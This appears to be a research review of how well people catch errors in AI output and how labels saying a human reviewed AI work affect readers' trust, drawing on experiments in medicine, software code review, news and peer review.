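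Doctors trained in AI literacy can still be misled by AI's mistakes. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received some with serious clinical errors that the researchers had inserted. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the training reduced the effect of the errors.

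### Checking an answer against its source

People are much better at catching errors when they can see the evidence. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, about 30% of which were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages that a search tool ranked as most relevant, and the last saw a different AI's explanation of the answer, without the article.

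| What people could consult | Time per answer | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 41% | 2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report. If 30% of answers are wrong and people accept a share w of those wrong answers, the acceptance rate minus the accuracy equals 0.6w − 0.3. For the group with AI explanations, which accepted 86.5% of all answers, this gives a w of about 0.595, so the group caught about 40.5% of the wrong answers.

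Overall accuracy barely differed between the three groups, and the differences were not statistically significant. People who read AI explanations missed more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the full article, but they offset this by almost never rejecting a correct answer. A manager who looked only at accuracy and speed would pick the AI explanations, even though the people who read them were the worst of the three groups at catching errors.

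The researchers told this group that "a different AI will check the answer", but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer it received. It still sometimes explained why an answer was wrong. People did not rate the explanations as more trustworthy than the passages or the article, but they rated their trust in the AI that had produced the answers at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 in the group with the full article. The apparent second check seems to have raised their opinion of the first AI.

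All three groups were about equally accurate on short facts, such as a location, but on summaries and lists, such as a study's main finding, people with AI explanations were significantly less accurate than people with the full article. Most of what clinics, law firms and publishers review is more like these summaries than like short facts.

Members of the public caught 74% of errors when they had an article to hand, while doctors caught about a third of the errors in messages, but the tasks were very different. The public only had to judge whether a statement was correct by comparing it with a text, and the analysis excluded responses from people who had hardly opened the material. The doctors had to write to patients, and two of the four errors required them to recognise an emergency that the draft had not mentioned.

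### Time, rarity, fluency and order

Spending more time doesn't always mean catching more errors. The people who saw three passages were faster than those with the full article and caught at least as many wrong answers, presumably because they spent less of their time searching. But a reviewer who has no time to open the source loses that advantage.

Errors may also be harder to catch when they are rare. Wrong items made up 22% of the drafts in the simulation by Biro and colleagues and 30% of the answers or later mammograms in the other two experiments. A hospital would be unlikely to buy a tool that failed so often. Biro and colleagues suspect that their doctors' attention slipped because most of the drafts were fine. If so, attention would slip further with a more accurate tool. But these experiments didn't vary the share of errors, so they can't show how steeply the detection rate falls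 as errors become rarer.

The evidence that fluent writing hides errors is thinner than often assumed. NEJM Clinician calls plausible-sounding errors a "fluency trap", and a confident, well-written sentence plausibly attracts less suspicion than a clumsy one. But *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the studies it found had not tested this directly. A direct test would need to put the same error in both polished and awkward prose. The result from Irons and colleagues is suggestive, but their explanations differed from the passages in content as well as style.

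Explanations do not reliably help reviewers either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations and that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found in radiology that the form of the advice can matter a great deal. Doctors who saw a language model's standard output were 5 points more accurate than doctors without advice, but that difference could be due to chance.

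An organisation can more easily change whether reviewers see the AI's answer before or after forming their own. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, doctors made their own diagnosis first and then got help from a language model. Of 1,680 pairs of attempts, 26% changed from wrong to right and none changed from right to wrong. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment instead saw the suggestion together with the image, and many of them made errors by following it.

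The two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole contrast to whether people formed a view before seeing the AI's output. The result also depends on how often the model was wrong in those cases, since a doctor can only abandon a correct diagnosis for a wrong one if the model offers a wrong one. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people with a correct answer still gave it up for the AI's wrong one about a fifth of the time. Forming a view first probably helps, but it takes up most of the time that the AI was supposed to save, because a doctor who has already written a full reply has little use for a draft.

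### Twice as much to review

Reviewers in experiments get a fixed number of items, but a workplace reviewer's workload can grow. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had called in June 2025 for doubling output with AI. By April 2026, developers were submitting about three times as many pull requests (proposed code changes) as in early 2025. The number of reviewers had grown only by half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

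The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Those reviewers may have read the changes carefully, but there is no way to tell from an approval alone.

The drop in coverage matters even if reviewers are still as good at spotting errors. If they catch a third of the errors in the changes they examine, and errors are equally common in the changes they skip, they would have caught about 30% of all errors before the drop and 23% after it.

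Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, and across the company it fell slightly. The pattern of bug fixes in the two weeks after a change gave no sign of trouble either. AI reviewers may have made up for the lost human reviews, since the share of changes they examined rose from about 19% to 84%. The lost reviews may also not have been catching many serious errors, or the damage may take longer to appear or not lead to a reversal. He and colleagues take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that counting reversals misses many defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

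The company's AI-written changes were no less likely than other changes to get a human review, after controlling for author, month and size, and they received about 9% more comments. So developers do not seem to have scrutinized code less because an AI wrote it. Human review became less thorough for all changes because there was too much to check, and a colleague's approval became weaker evidence that anyone had examined the code closely.

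### Where review works and where it does harm

Reviewers can remove most errors when they know what the output should be. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes typed by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone checking dictation often knows what the speaker meant, and a misheard word tends to look out of place. Omissions are hard to spot even in dictation. Checking also takes time, and clinicians in one simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note.

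Human review is hardest to justify on tasks where the AI is now better than the reviewer. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on a JAMA essay in which Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that doctors who correct such an AI are likely to make its results worse. They cite a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, which found that combining people with AI improved results when the people were better on their own, but produced worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better.

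*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a small trial of whether access to a language model improved doctors' reasoning on written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with access scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors gained almost nothing from access, even though the model on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

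AI has improved a lot since then, so the range of tasks where this happens is probably growing. The essay cites a test on difficult real cases in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, ranked the correct diagnosis first 60% of the time. Twenty internal medicine doctors did so 16% of the time on a subset of the cases. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and that a few recent studies found doctors did as well as AI or better. Two of the four also have financial interests in medical AI companies.

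Many of these experiments tested people who used AI as an adviser and made the decision themselves. A reviewer usually starts from a draft that will go out unless they change it, which gives them fewer opportunities to spoil a correct answer. As a rough guide to how often reviewers might do so, Irons and colleagues found that people with the full article wrongly rejected 9% of the correct answers and caught 74% of the wrong ones. If those rates held, their verdicts would be more accurate than accepting everything only if the AI were wrong more than about 11% of the time. For people with the three passages, who rejected more of both the correct and the wrong answers, the threshold is about 16%.

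When a reviewer wrongly rejects a correct answer, the only result may be a second check. The harm comes when the reviewer replaces it with a wrong answer and sends that. An organisation can limit this risk by having reviewers change only what they can verify and refer other doubts to someone who can settle them. Even a doctor who diagnoses less accurately than the AI can verify some details, for example by checking a vaccination record that the AI has never seen.

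## What review labels do to readers' trust and checking

Readers usually know about a review only from its label. In most experiments, people trust AI work less than human work even when the label says that a human helped with or revised it. These results don't settle whether review labels make readers too trusting, because most of the experiments gave readers nothing false to accept, and few varied only the statement about human review.

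### A doctor behind the chatbot

The closest thing to a pure test of these labels comes from medicine. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) ran two online experiments in which people read four short exchanges between a patient and a digital health platform, about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. Everyone read the same answers, but one group believed they were written by a doctor, another by a chatbot, and a third by a doctor and an AI working together. The first experiment had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities. The second had 1,230, who matched the British population in age, gender and ethnicity.

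In the second experiment, the chatbot group's source was "an AI-supported chatbot", and the combined source was "an AI-supported chatbot, revised and supplemented by a licensed medical doctor". The two groups therefore differed by little more than a review disclosure, though "supplemented" implies that the doctor had also added material.

In the first experiment, people rated the doctor's advice as more reliable than the chatbot's by 0.28 standard deviations, and more reliable than the combined advice by 0.29. These gaps are small, since a random person from the doctor group would give a higher rating than one from the chatbot group about 58% of the time. Ratings of the chatbot and the combined source did not differ significantly in reliability or empathy. The second experiment showed the same pattern, and people in it were also less willing to follow the advice if AI had played any part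 in it, by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

Adding a licensed doctor to the chatbot's label therefore had no measurable benefit. With 350 people per group, the first experiment could easily have missed a benefit of a tenth of a standard deviation, but it would probably have detected one large enough to close the gap between the chatbot and the doctor.

If the ratings reflect what people believed, they gave the doctor's revision no credit. That is too little trust, because even a reviewer who catches only a third of the errors makes the advice more reliable. The combined label was also true, since ChatGPT 3.5 had drafted the answers and a physician had edited them, added information and checked their accuracy.

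Participants were imagining someone else's problem, and real patients may weigh a doctor's involvement differently. The only behaviour that Reis and colleagues recorded differed in direction from their other results. At the end of the second experiment, people could save a link to the platform, and 22.9% of the combined group did, compared with 18.5% of the chatbot group and 19.3% of the doctor group. These differences could be due to chance, and saving a link may show curiosity more than trust.

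Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested a label that puts the doctor first, "Doctor assisted by A.I." They took questions and doctors' answers from a telemedicine site and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer the same questions. One hundred people then rated ten answers each. At the start, each person read that all the answers came from a doctor, from an AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of who or what had written them.

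The labels made little difference on most measures, but people found accurate AI answers more trustworthy under the doctor label than under the AI label (p = 0.013) or the assisted-doctor label (p = 0.01). The paper reports no advantage for the assisted-doctor label over the AI label, though with only about 33 readers per label, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage.

Doctors may also rate AI answers lower when they know AI wrote them. In a preliminary comparison by Shekar and colleagues, three physicians who knew the source of each answer rated the AI's answers less accurate than the doctors', while six who did not know rated the two about equally.

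Some statements about human involvement may raise trust more than others. Reis and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people trusted a combination of human and AI significantly more when assured that humans would keep the final decision. A note that someone revised the text doesn't give that assurance. Outside medicine, *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people who disclosed using AI in their work were trusted less, even when they added that a human had reviewed the output.

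### The sentence about human review in a news label

Research on news gives review statements a better record. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports a project by Trusting News, an American organisation that trains journalists, and Benjamin Toff of the University of Minnesota. One of its experiments built a label up in steps. It had 3,995 participants, who each read one of four stories from an invented news outlet. Some saw no label, and some saw a label saying that no AI was used. The rest saw one of four AI labels:

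- AI was used
- AI was used, and how
- AI was used, how, and that a human reviewed the result
- AI was used, how, that a human reviewed the result, and why the outlet used AI

Apart from length, the second and third labels differ only in what they say about human review, so this is one of the few designs that can isolate the effect of disclosing review in a realistic label.

Among people who saw an AI label, confidence in the outlet and comfort with the label rose as the label gave more information. But confidence was highest among people who saw no label or read that no AI was used. This is good evidence that a fuller label, including a review statement, does better than a bare one. The evidence is weaker on how much of the improvement came from the review statement, because Trusting News does not single out the step that added human review.

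The same project surveyed the audiences of ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland. A journalist had reviewed all the AI-assisted content, and most of the newsrooms' labels said so, but 42% of respondents said the label made them less likely to trust the story, while 30% said it made them more likely. These respondents had chosen to answer a survey about AI, and 80% of them had a university degree. They also had no unlabelled version for comparison, so someone who dislikes AI may report a loss of trust that an experiment wouldn't detect.

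Audiences are much more enthusiastic about human review when asked about it in the abstract. In an earlier Trusting News survey, 91.5% said it was very important to know whether a human had been involved and had reviewed the content before publication. Trusting News' *Emphasize human involvement to build trust with your use of AI*, a newsletter for journalists, concludes that audiences are most comfortable when people review the content. It contrasts this with a Los Angeles Times notice telling readers that journalists did not review AI-written counterpoints to the newspaper's opinion pieces before publication.

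Both findings can be true, because a reader may prefer a reviewed AI article to an unreviewed one and still like an article without AI best. Public accounts of the research tend to emphasize the second preference. For example, *People want journalists to say when they use AI* (2026), a report by the radio station WYSO, presents the 42% figure as a paradox of transparency.

### Whose work it seems to be

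The order in which a label mentions the human and the AI can matter a great deal. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 short comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Each participant saw either one label on every comment or no label at all, and at the end rated how much they trusted the commenter. People had actually written the comments with AI assistance.

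| Label | Trust in the commenter (out of 5) | Rated logic of flawed comments (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.69 | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.06 | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.93 | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.83 | 2.40 |

People trusted commenters labelled "human with AI assistance" significantly more than those labelled as AI or left unlabelled. The label "AI with human assistance" had no such advantage. When Nahar and colleagues asked people how they thought the comments were written, people took the first label to mean human ideas that AI had polished, and the second to mean AI ideas that humans had refined.

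Most review disclosures, including CNET's notice and the line in UC San Diego's messages, describe the second arrangement. These results suggest that such disclosures would do little to increase trust. That is consistent with what Reis and colleagues found for a chatbot whose answers a doctor had revised.

Naming the human first in a label does not reliably help, though. The label "Doctor assisted by A.I." in the experiment by Shekar and colleagues also named the human first, and it had no benefit. That study was small, and people may hold medical advice to a different standard from online comments, so the two results are hard to compare.

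Labels that suggest less automation also seem to make messages more credible. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes an experiment by Merle, Krueger and Schneider in which people found messages labeled "AI-generated" less credible than those labeled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced". The three phrases suggest different amounts of human work, so readers who believe that human work prevents errors may be responding reasonably rather than out of bias.

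A review label becomes a problem when it gives readers the wrong impression of how much work people did. *More Human or More AI?* (2026) tested diagrams showing how people and AI had contributed to a news article. A timeline organised by task led readers to perceive more human involvement in articles that were mostly AI's work. A timeline organised by role made the AI's contribution seem larger in articles that were mostly human work.

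### Compared with what?

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing review labels with different things. Suppose readers rate their trust in an article at 70 out of 100 when it has no label, 55 when it has a bare AI label, and 62 when the AI label also mentions human review. Researchers who compare the two labels would correctly report that mentioning human review raises trust by 7 points, while those who compare the longer label with no label would also be correct to report that it lowers trust by 8.

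The numbers are invented, but the published results fit this pattern fairly well:

| Study | Label closest to a review disclosure | Against an AI label | Against a label crediting humans alone | Against no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reis and colleagues | Chatbot, revised and supplemented by a doctor | No difference | Less reliable | Not tested |
| Shekar and colleagues | Doctor assisted by AI | No difference reported | Less trust in accurate answers | Not tested |
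| Nahar and colleagues | AI with human assistance | No clear difference | Less trust | No clear difference |
| Trusting News | AI was used, how, and human review | More confidence | Less confidence | Less confidence |

None of the four experiments found that a statement of human review raised trust to the level of purely human work. The largest found that the statement, as part of a fuller label, improved on an AI label. The other three found no clear benefit over an AI label.

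One reason to expect review labels to help is that readers may underestimate human involvement when they see the word AI. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reports that Altay and Gilardi attributed this to readers assuming that AI had produced the content entirely, without human supervision. If so, a truthful human-review label corrects a mistaken belief, and some of the trust it restores is deserved.

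Labels may also reduce trust in the publisher more than trust in the text. Toff and Simon (2023), in *Or they could just not use it?*, gave 1,483 Americans one of three AI-generated stories, about the film Barbie, a BRICS summit or the Hunter Biden investigation. An AI label lowered trust in the invented outlet from 5.9 to 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, a little under a fifth of a standard deviation. The rated accuracy of the article hardly changed, from 2.06 to 2.03. Whether researchers find that a label harms trust can therefore depend on whether they ask about the outlet or the article.

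AI labels reduced trust most among people who already trusted the news and those who knew most about how journalists work. Trusting News saw the same pattern in its first experiment, and adding detail to the label reduced the loss mainly in these groups. A note about human review may therefore mostly reassure readers who expected an editor to be involved. Readers who knew less about journalism showed no significant change in confidence after seeing an AI label, so a review statement had little confidence to restore.

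Toff and Simon also found that the AI label did little harm when the article ended with a list of its sources. Readers can use such a list to check the article themselves, but with a review statement they have to trust that someone else did. No experiment described here compares the two directly.

Readers guess who wrote an article even when it has no label, so leaving the label off isn't neutral. In Toff and Simon's unlabelled groups, 18.6% of the people who left a comment mentioned AI unprompted, though the outlet's invented name, "Intelligent Press", may have encouraged them. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, participants trusted unlabelled comments least and ranked having no label as their least preferred option. The commenters' names were blurred, which may have added to the suspicion.

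Readers' assumptions about unlabelled text will probably keep changing. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that 51% of people across six countries now use AI systems such as ChatGPT weekly. In the Trusting News survey, more than 40% of people who used AI at least weekly said that a label made them more likely to trust the story, compared with 30% of all respondents. If readers come to assume that AI helped with most of what they read, they could start to trust text with a review label more than unlabelled text. The older experiments would then understate the label's effect.

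### Whether readers check

Prajod and colleagues recorded what readers did as well as what they said. They gave 40 people twelve short news articles, four in each of three sessions. ChatGPT had made small changes to some of the articles and largely written the others. Nobody saw a notice about the use of AI in the first session. In the second and third, one group saw a one-line notice and the other a detailed one.

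For articles that AI had largely written, the detailed notice listed the AI's tasks, including drafting and factual synthesis. It also said that "Human editors reviewed the final version prior to publication", mentioned editorial principles and gave an address for reporting errors. The researchers had in fact left these articles unchanged, except for cutting a paragraph when one was too long. For a lightly altered article, the notice said that a human journalist had reviewed, edited and approved all the content.

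After each article, readers could spend a token to see where the story came from. At the end of each session, they said whether they would subscribe to the outlet. The analysis covered 34 readers:

| Notice | Sources checked per article | Readers who would subscribe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 50% |
| One line about AI | 0.42 | 44% |
| Detailed, with human review | 0.46 | 28% |

Readers checked more often with the long notice, which mentioned human review, than they had without a notice, though one might fear the opposite. But the experiment never varied the review sentence separately from the rest of the notice. The one-line notice didn't mention review, and it raised checking by about 70% as much, so most of the increase probably didn't come from the statement that humans had reviewed the article.

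The difference in token spending between sessions may have little to do with the notices, because the session without a notice always came first. Readers believed their tokens were limited, which gave them a reason to save them early and spend them late. Eight readers said they had spent a token because they were on the last article, and four because they wanted to see how the system worked. In interviews, 22 readers named interest or curiosity as a reason for spending a token, and 19 mentioned trust.

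A token revealed only the original publisher's logo and the headline of its article. A reader could use these to judge whether the source was reputable, but not to check whether a figure was right.

The fall in subscriptions reflects trust more directly, because readers gave a lack of trust as their main reason for refusing. However, the fall is based on very few decisions. The reported percentages imply that 18 readers saw the detailed notice in two sessions each, so 28% is 10 of 36 decisions, compared with 17 of 34 in the first session. The overall difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059), but the difference for the sessions of largely AI-written articles was, with 4 of 18 readers willing to subscribe (p = 0.046). The fixed order of the sessions affects this comparison too, since readers may have tired of the outlet.

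On the trust questionnaire, the detailed notice lowered scores for lifestyle articles from 9.9 to 9.2 out of 15 but did not change scores for political articles. The drop still conflicts with the Trusting News experiment, in which longer labels did better than short ones. The two sets of notices differed in wording, and more detail about the AI's tasks can alarm readers while a mention of human review reassures them. The Trusting News experiment was also about a hundred times larger and used a separate group for each label, so it deserves more weight on this point.

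Readers' stated preferences did not match their reactions. Of the 34 readers, 22 said they preferred the detailed notice. Some complained that the one-line notice left things out, including an assurance that a human had approved the article.

Nahar and colleagues found a hint that some labels reduce effort. People who believed a human had written the comments, alone or with AI assistance, spent an average of 25 minutes and 5 seconds on them, about 11% less than the 28 minutes and 17 seconds spent by the other groups. Participants could not look anything up, so the time measures careful reading at best. The label most like a review disclosure, "AI with human assistance", was in the slower group.

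Labels that stress the human author may therefore make people read less carefully, while labels that stress the AI may prompt them to check. A typical review disclosure stresses both the human and the AI, and these experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

### Labels that readers miss

A label can affect only the readers who notice it. In a second experiment by Trusting News and Toff, 2,008 people read a story from Swiss Info or USA Today, with the same label wording in different places. More than 80% said they had noticed the label when it was in a sidebar or at the bottom of the article. When it appeared only after the reader moved the cursor over an icon or phrase, 44% noticed it on average, and only 26% on a translated story. CNET's original notice was hidden in this way behind the byline.

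Even people who are told to read a label can miss it. Prajod and colleagues put their label at the top of the article and told participants to read it first, but six of the 40 said afterwards that they had not noticed or read it in at least one session. In Reis and colleagues' second experiment, 137 people, about one in ten of those who finished, could not correctly name the source of the advice they had just rated.

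Both teams left these people out of their analysis. That is reasonable for measuring a label's effect on people who notice it, but it overstates the effect on the whole audience. If a label lowers trust by 0.4 points among those who notice it and 44% notice it, the average drop across all readers is less than 0.2 points. Any false reassurance from a review statement would shrink in the same way. An experiment that puts the statement at the top of the page cannot predict the effect of a statement behind an icon.

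Longer labels are also easier to notice. In the first Trusting News experiment, people were most likely to notice the label that included an explanation of how and why AI was used and a statement that a human had reviewed the result. They were less likely to notice a bare statement that AI was used. Adding a sentence about human review may therefore alert more readers to the AI, as well as reassure those who would have noticed the label anyway. People who saw the longer labels still had more confidence in the outlet, so the reassurance may be somewhat stronger than the averages suggest.

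Simon reports that across nine countries, an average of 24% of respondents recalled seeing an AI label on news in the previous week, while 57% recalled seeing or using AI-generated answers in search results. The figure for labels may be low because publishers rarely use them or because readers overlook them. The survey asked about AI labels in general, and there is no matching figure for statements of human review.

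### Wrong content under a review label

Most of the experiments above cannot show whether a review label leads people to accept something false. In the study by Reis and colleagues, a physician had checked the answers. Neither Trusting News nor Prajod and colleagues compared labels on correct and incorrect versions of a story.

Experiments that included false content suggest that bare AI labels make people more sceptical of both true and false content. Toff and Simon describe work by Longoni and colleagues (2022), who found that people were more likely to disbelieve headlines written by AI than headlines written by humans. As a result, they correctly rejected more false headlines but also wrongly rejected more true ones. Altay and Gilardi's labels also lowered the perceived accuracy of both true and false headlines. If a review statement does no more than reduce this scepticism, readers will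 accept more true claims but also more false ones.

Only two of the experiments described here combine wrong or flawed content with a label that mentions both a human and an AI, and neither label uses the word "reviewed".

In the study by Shekar and colleagues, four physicians had rated the accuracy of each AI answer. The doctor label raised trust in the accurate answers, but the labels had no significant effect on trust in the inaccurate ones (p = 0.49). This does not show that the doctor label's effect depended on accuracy, because one result can be significant and the other not even when the two effects are similar in size. With so few people per label, the study could have missed a fair-sized increase in trust in the inaccurate answers from the doctor label.

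Many of those answers were also more doubtful than false, since an answer counted as inaccurate if most of the physicians said "maybe" or worse. In a separate experiment without labels, people with no medical training struggled to tell inaccurate answers from accurate ones. They judged 87% of the inaccurate answers to be valid, compared with 95% of the accurate ones and 81% of the answers written by doctors. Because readers already accept most inaccurate answers without a label, a reassuring label could increase that acceptance only slightly.

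Nahar and colleagues found more worrying results. People rated logically sound comments about the same under every label, at 3.84 on average. Without a label, they rated flawed comments about 1.4 points lower than sound ones. When the label named a human author, with or without AI assistance, the gap shrank to about half a point. People who saw these labels were therefore much worse at telling good arguments from bad ones, and they were about as confident in their judgements as people who saw the AI labels.

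The label closest to a review disclosure, "AI with human assistance", did not cause this damage. The gap between sound and flawed comments was about 1.25 points under that label, compared with about 1.3 under the plain AI label. The danger seems to come from labels that lead readers to think of a person as the author. A notice that opens with a named writer and mentions AI only as an aid might give that impression, even if the AI wrote most of the text.

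The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The effect, nearly a point on a five-point scale, is far larger than those in the medical and news experiments. The task was also unusual, because half of the comments contained a fallacy and participants had just read an introduction to fallacies. Outside the experiment, readers would see fewer flawed arguments and would not be looking for them.

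Beyond these two experiments, there is almost no evidence on whether people accept more errors when they read that a human has reviewed an AI's output. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, list 18 studies of how people handle AI output, most of which included errors. Those studies tested highlighting, explanations, source links, expressions of uncertainty and warnings, but none tested a label about human review. Blanchard and colleagues discuss human review as a way for an organisation to improve answers before anyone sees them, but do not consider the effect of announcing it.

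They also point out that most of the studies measured whether people relied on the output, and few measured whether they doubted it or tried to verify it. In one of the studies, drawing attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims. In another, medical students who saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes followed its diagnostic advice about as much as those who saw no warning. So readers who trust a reviewed AI article less than a human-written one may still believe the AI article's errors.

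## Peer-review marks, expert badges and certification seals

Journals, social networks and certification companies vouched for content and websites long before AI wrote any of it. Research on their marks shows how people respond to a claim that something has been checked when they have no reason to be suspicious of AI.

### Peer-reviewed papers and preprints

A preprint is a scientific paper that its authors release before other scientists have reviewed it for a journal. If people value peer review, they should find the same result less credible in a preprint than in a journal.

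Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle (2022), in *Caution, Preprint!*, tested this in five experiments in Germany and the United States. In four of them, people used a seven-point scale to rate the credibility of five findings from psychology and economics, such as the finding that poverty drains people's attention. Some read that the findings came from peer-reviewed articles, and others read that they came from preprints. All five had appeared in *Nature* or *Science*.

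| Participants | What preprint readers learned about peer review | Peer-reviewed | Preprint | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 204 Germans | Nothing | 4.24 | 4.09 | 0.18 |
| 466 Americans | Nothing | 4.73 | 4.58 | 0.14 |
| 113 Germans | A paragraph on how it works | 4.15 | 3.67 | 0.70 |
| 727 Americans, in four groups | Only that preprints do not go through it | 4.65 | 4.42 | 0.21 |
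| | Short explanation from the preprint's authors | 4.65 | 4.39 | 0.25 |
| | Same explanation, no source given | 4.65 | 4.31 | 0.33 |

Without an explanation, the gap between ratings of journal articles and preprints was small and could be due to chance. It was statistically significant in every group that learned that preprints skip peer review. In the remaining experiment, 52 Germans read the explanation and then rated the two kinds of publication directly, giving journal articles an average of 5.63 and preprints 4.00.

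The explanation seems to have worked mainly by lowering trust in preprints. The rating for preprints fell from 4.09 in the first German experiment to 3.67 in the second, while the rating for reviewed articles hardly changed. The two experiments had different participants, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that a publisher that explains its review process may lower trust in its unreviewed work more than it raises trust in its reviewed work.

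The American results are less convincing than the German ones. The gap grew from 0.14 without an explanation to at most 0.33 with one, and an increase of that size between two separate experiments could be due to chance. Wingen and colleagues also excluded Americans who twice failed a comprehension check (37% of recruits in one experiment and 30% in the other), so the results describe fairly attentive readers.

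Later experiments that put the information in a news story found no effect. In a study by Ratcliff (2024), American adults read a news article about COVID-19 research. According to Digital Scholarship, mentioning that the research was a preprint changed neither their opinion of the article nor their attitudes to vaccines. Wicke (2025), in *Preprints in COVID-19 news coverage*, repeated the test with 837 students and 431 members of the public. Both groups noticed the disclosure, but it had no direct effect on their trust in the article or the scientists.

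The most likely reason is that most people don't know what "preprint" means. The Publication Plan's *What do the public think of preprints* (2025) describes a study in which over 1,700 American adults tried to define the term after reading a news article about a preprint. Only 30% showed some understanding, or 17% when students were excluded. Some articles defined the term and explained that the findings had not been peer reviewed, which helped students but made little difference to everyone else. According to the PLOS blog Absolutely Maybe, some people took "preprint" to mean complete and credible work that was about to appear in print.

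The exact percentages depend on how strictly the researchers marked the answers, as scientists pointed out in ASAPbio's *Public Understanding of Preprints*, a review of the study. Alice Fleerackers, who worked on both this research and Ratcliff's, told the University of Georgia's *What is a preprint* that labelling research as a preprint, even with a brief definition, "doesn't seem to move the needle".

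People can also understand that experts have checked a paper without knowing how much those experts catch. The paragraph that Wingen and colleagues gave their German participants called peer review the gold standard and said it was meant to ensure particularly high quality. It did not mention that reviewers miss most of the major errors that researchers plant in papers to test them, so participants couldn't judge from it how much a peer-review mark was worth. Because both groups read the same findings, the experiments can't show whether the mark makes people accept flawed research.

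Wingen and colleagues examined 200 preprints and found that 27.5% stated that they were preprints and 15.5% mentioned that they had not been peer reviewed. None explained that peer review is a form of quality control.

### Badges and seals on health information

The blue tick on X, formerly Twitter, originally showed that an account belonged to the person it named. Neely and Witkowski (2024), in *Social Media Authentication and Users’ Assessments of Health Information*, tested whether the tick makes medical advice more convincing. They showed 534 social media users in Florida two real posts by doctors, one about how well COVID-19 vaccines work and one about a study of measles vaccines and autism. Each person saw each post either with its tick or with the tick edited out.

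| | Without the tick | With the tick |
|---|---|---|
| Confident that the COVID-19 post was accurate | 55.2% | 58.3% |
| Confident that the measles post was accurate | 54.7% | 59.9% |
| Likely to follow the author of the COVID-19 post | 17.5% | 20.3% |
| Likely to follow the author of the measles post | 20.2% | 23.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the tick did not make people meaningfully more likely to share or like the posts. A large effect is unlikely, but all four differences point in the same direction, and with about 267 people per group the experiment could have missed a ten-percentage-point rise in confidence. By comparison, the odds of believing the COVID-19 post were 14 times as high among people who trusted public health officials a lot as among those who did not trust them at all.

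Two earlier experiments that Neely and Witkowski cite also found that verification badges did not make posts more credible. Yet in another study, people named verification as a sign of credibility when they talked about social media in general. Similarly, audiences of AI-assisted news strongly favour human review when surveyed about it but respond much less to an actual label.

One explanation is that people overlook the tick. Neely and Witkowski mention a study in which just over half of users noticed it, and they deliberately did not draw attention to it. Another is that people know the tick confirms who wrote a post, which is weak evidence that the post is right. By 2023 it also required a subscription of $8 to $11 a month. Readers may therefore be right to ignore such a badge.

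The wider research on health information is also mixed. *Source Credibility Labels and Other Nudging Interventions* (2024), a systematic review, found 13 papers that tested 15 ways of steering people towards better health information online. Eight had some positive effect and seven had no significant effect. The 15 varied widely and included charts, the number of likes on a post and extra tables on Wikipedia, so these totals are weak evidence about labels in particular.

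One of the positive results came from Vu and Chen (2023), who marked health articles with a green tick or a red cross to show whether they had passed a third-party check. People who saw the tick found the article more credible than those who saw the cross did, and were more willing to follow its advice and share it. As the review describes it, nobody saw an unmarked article, so the whole effect could have come from the red cross putting people off. Changing the author's credentials made no significant difference.

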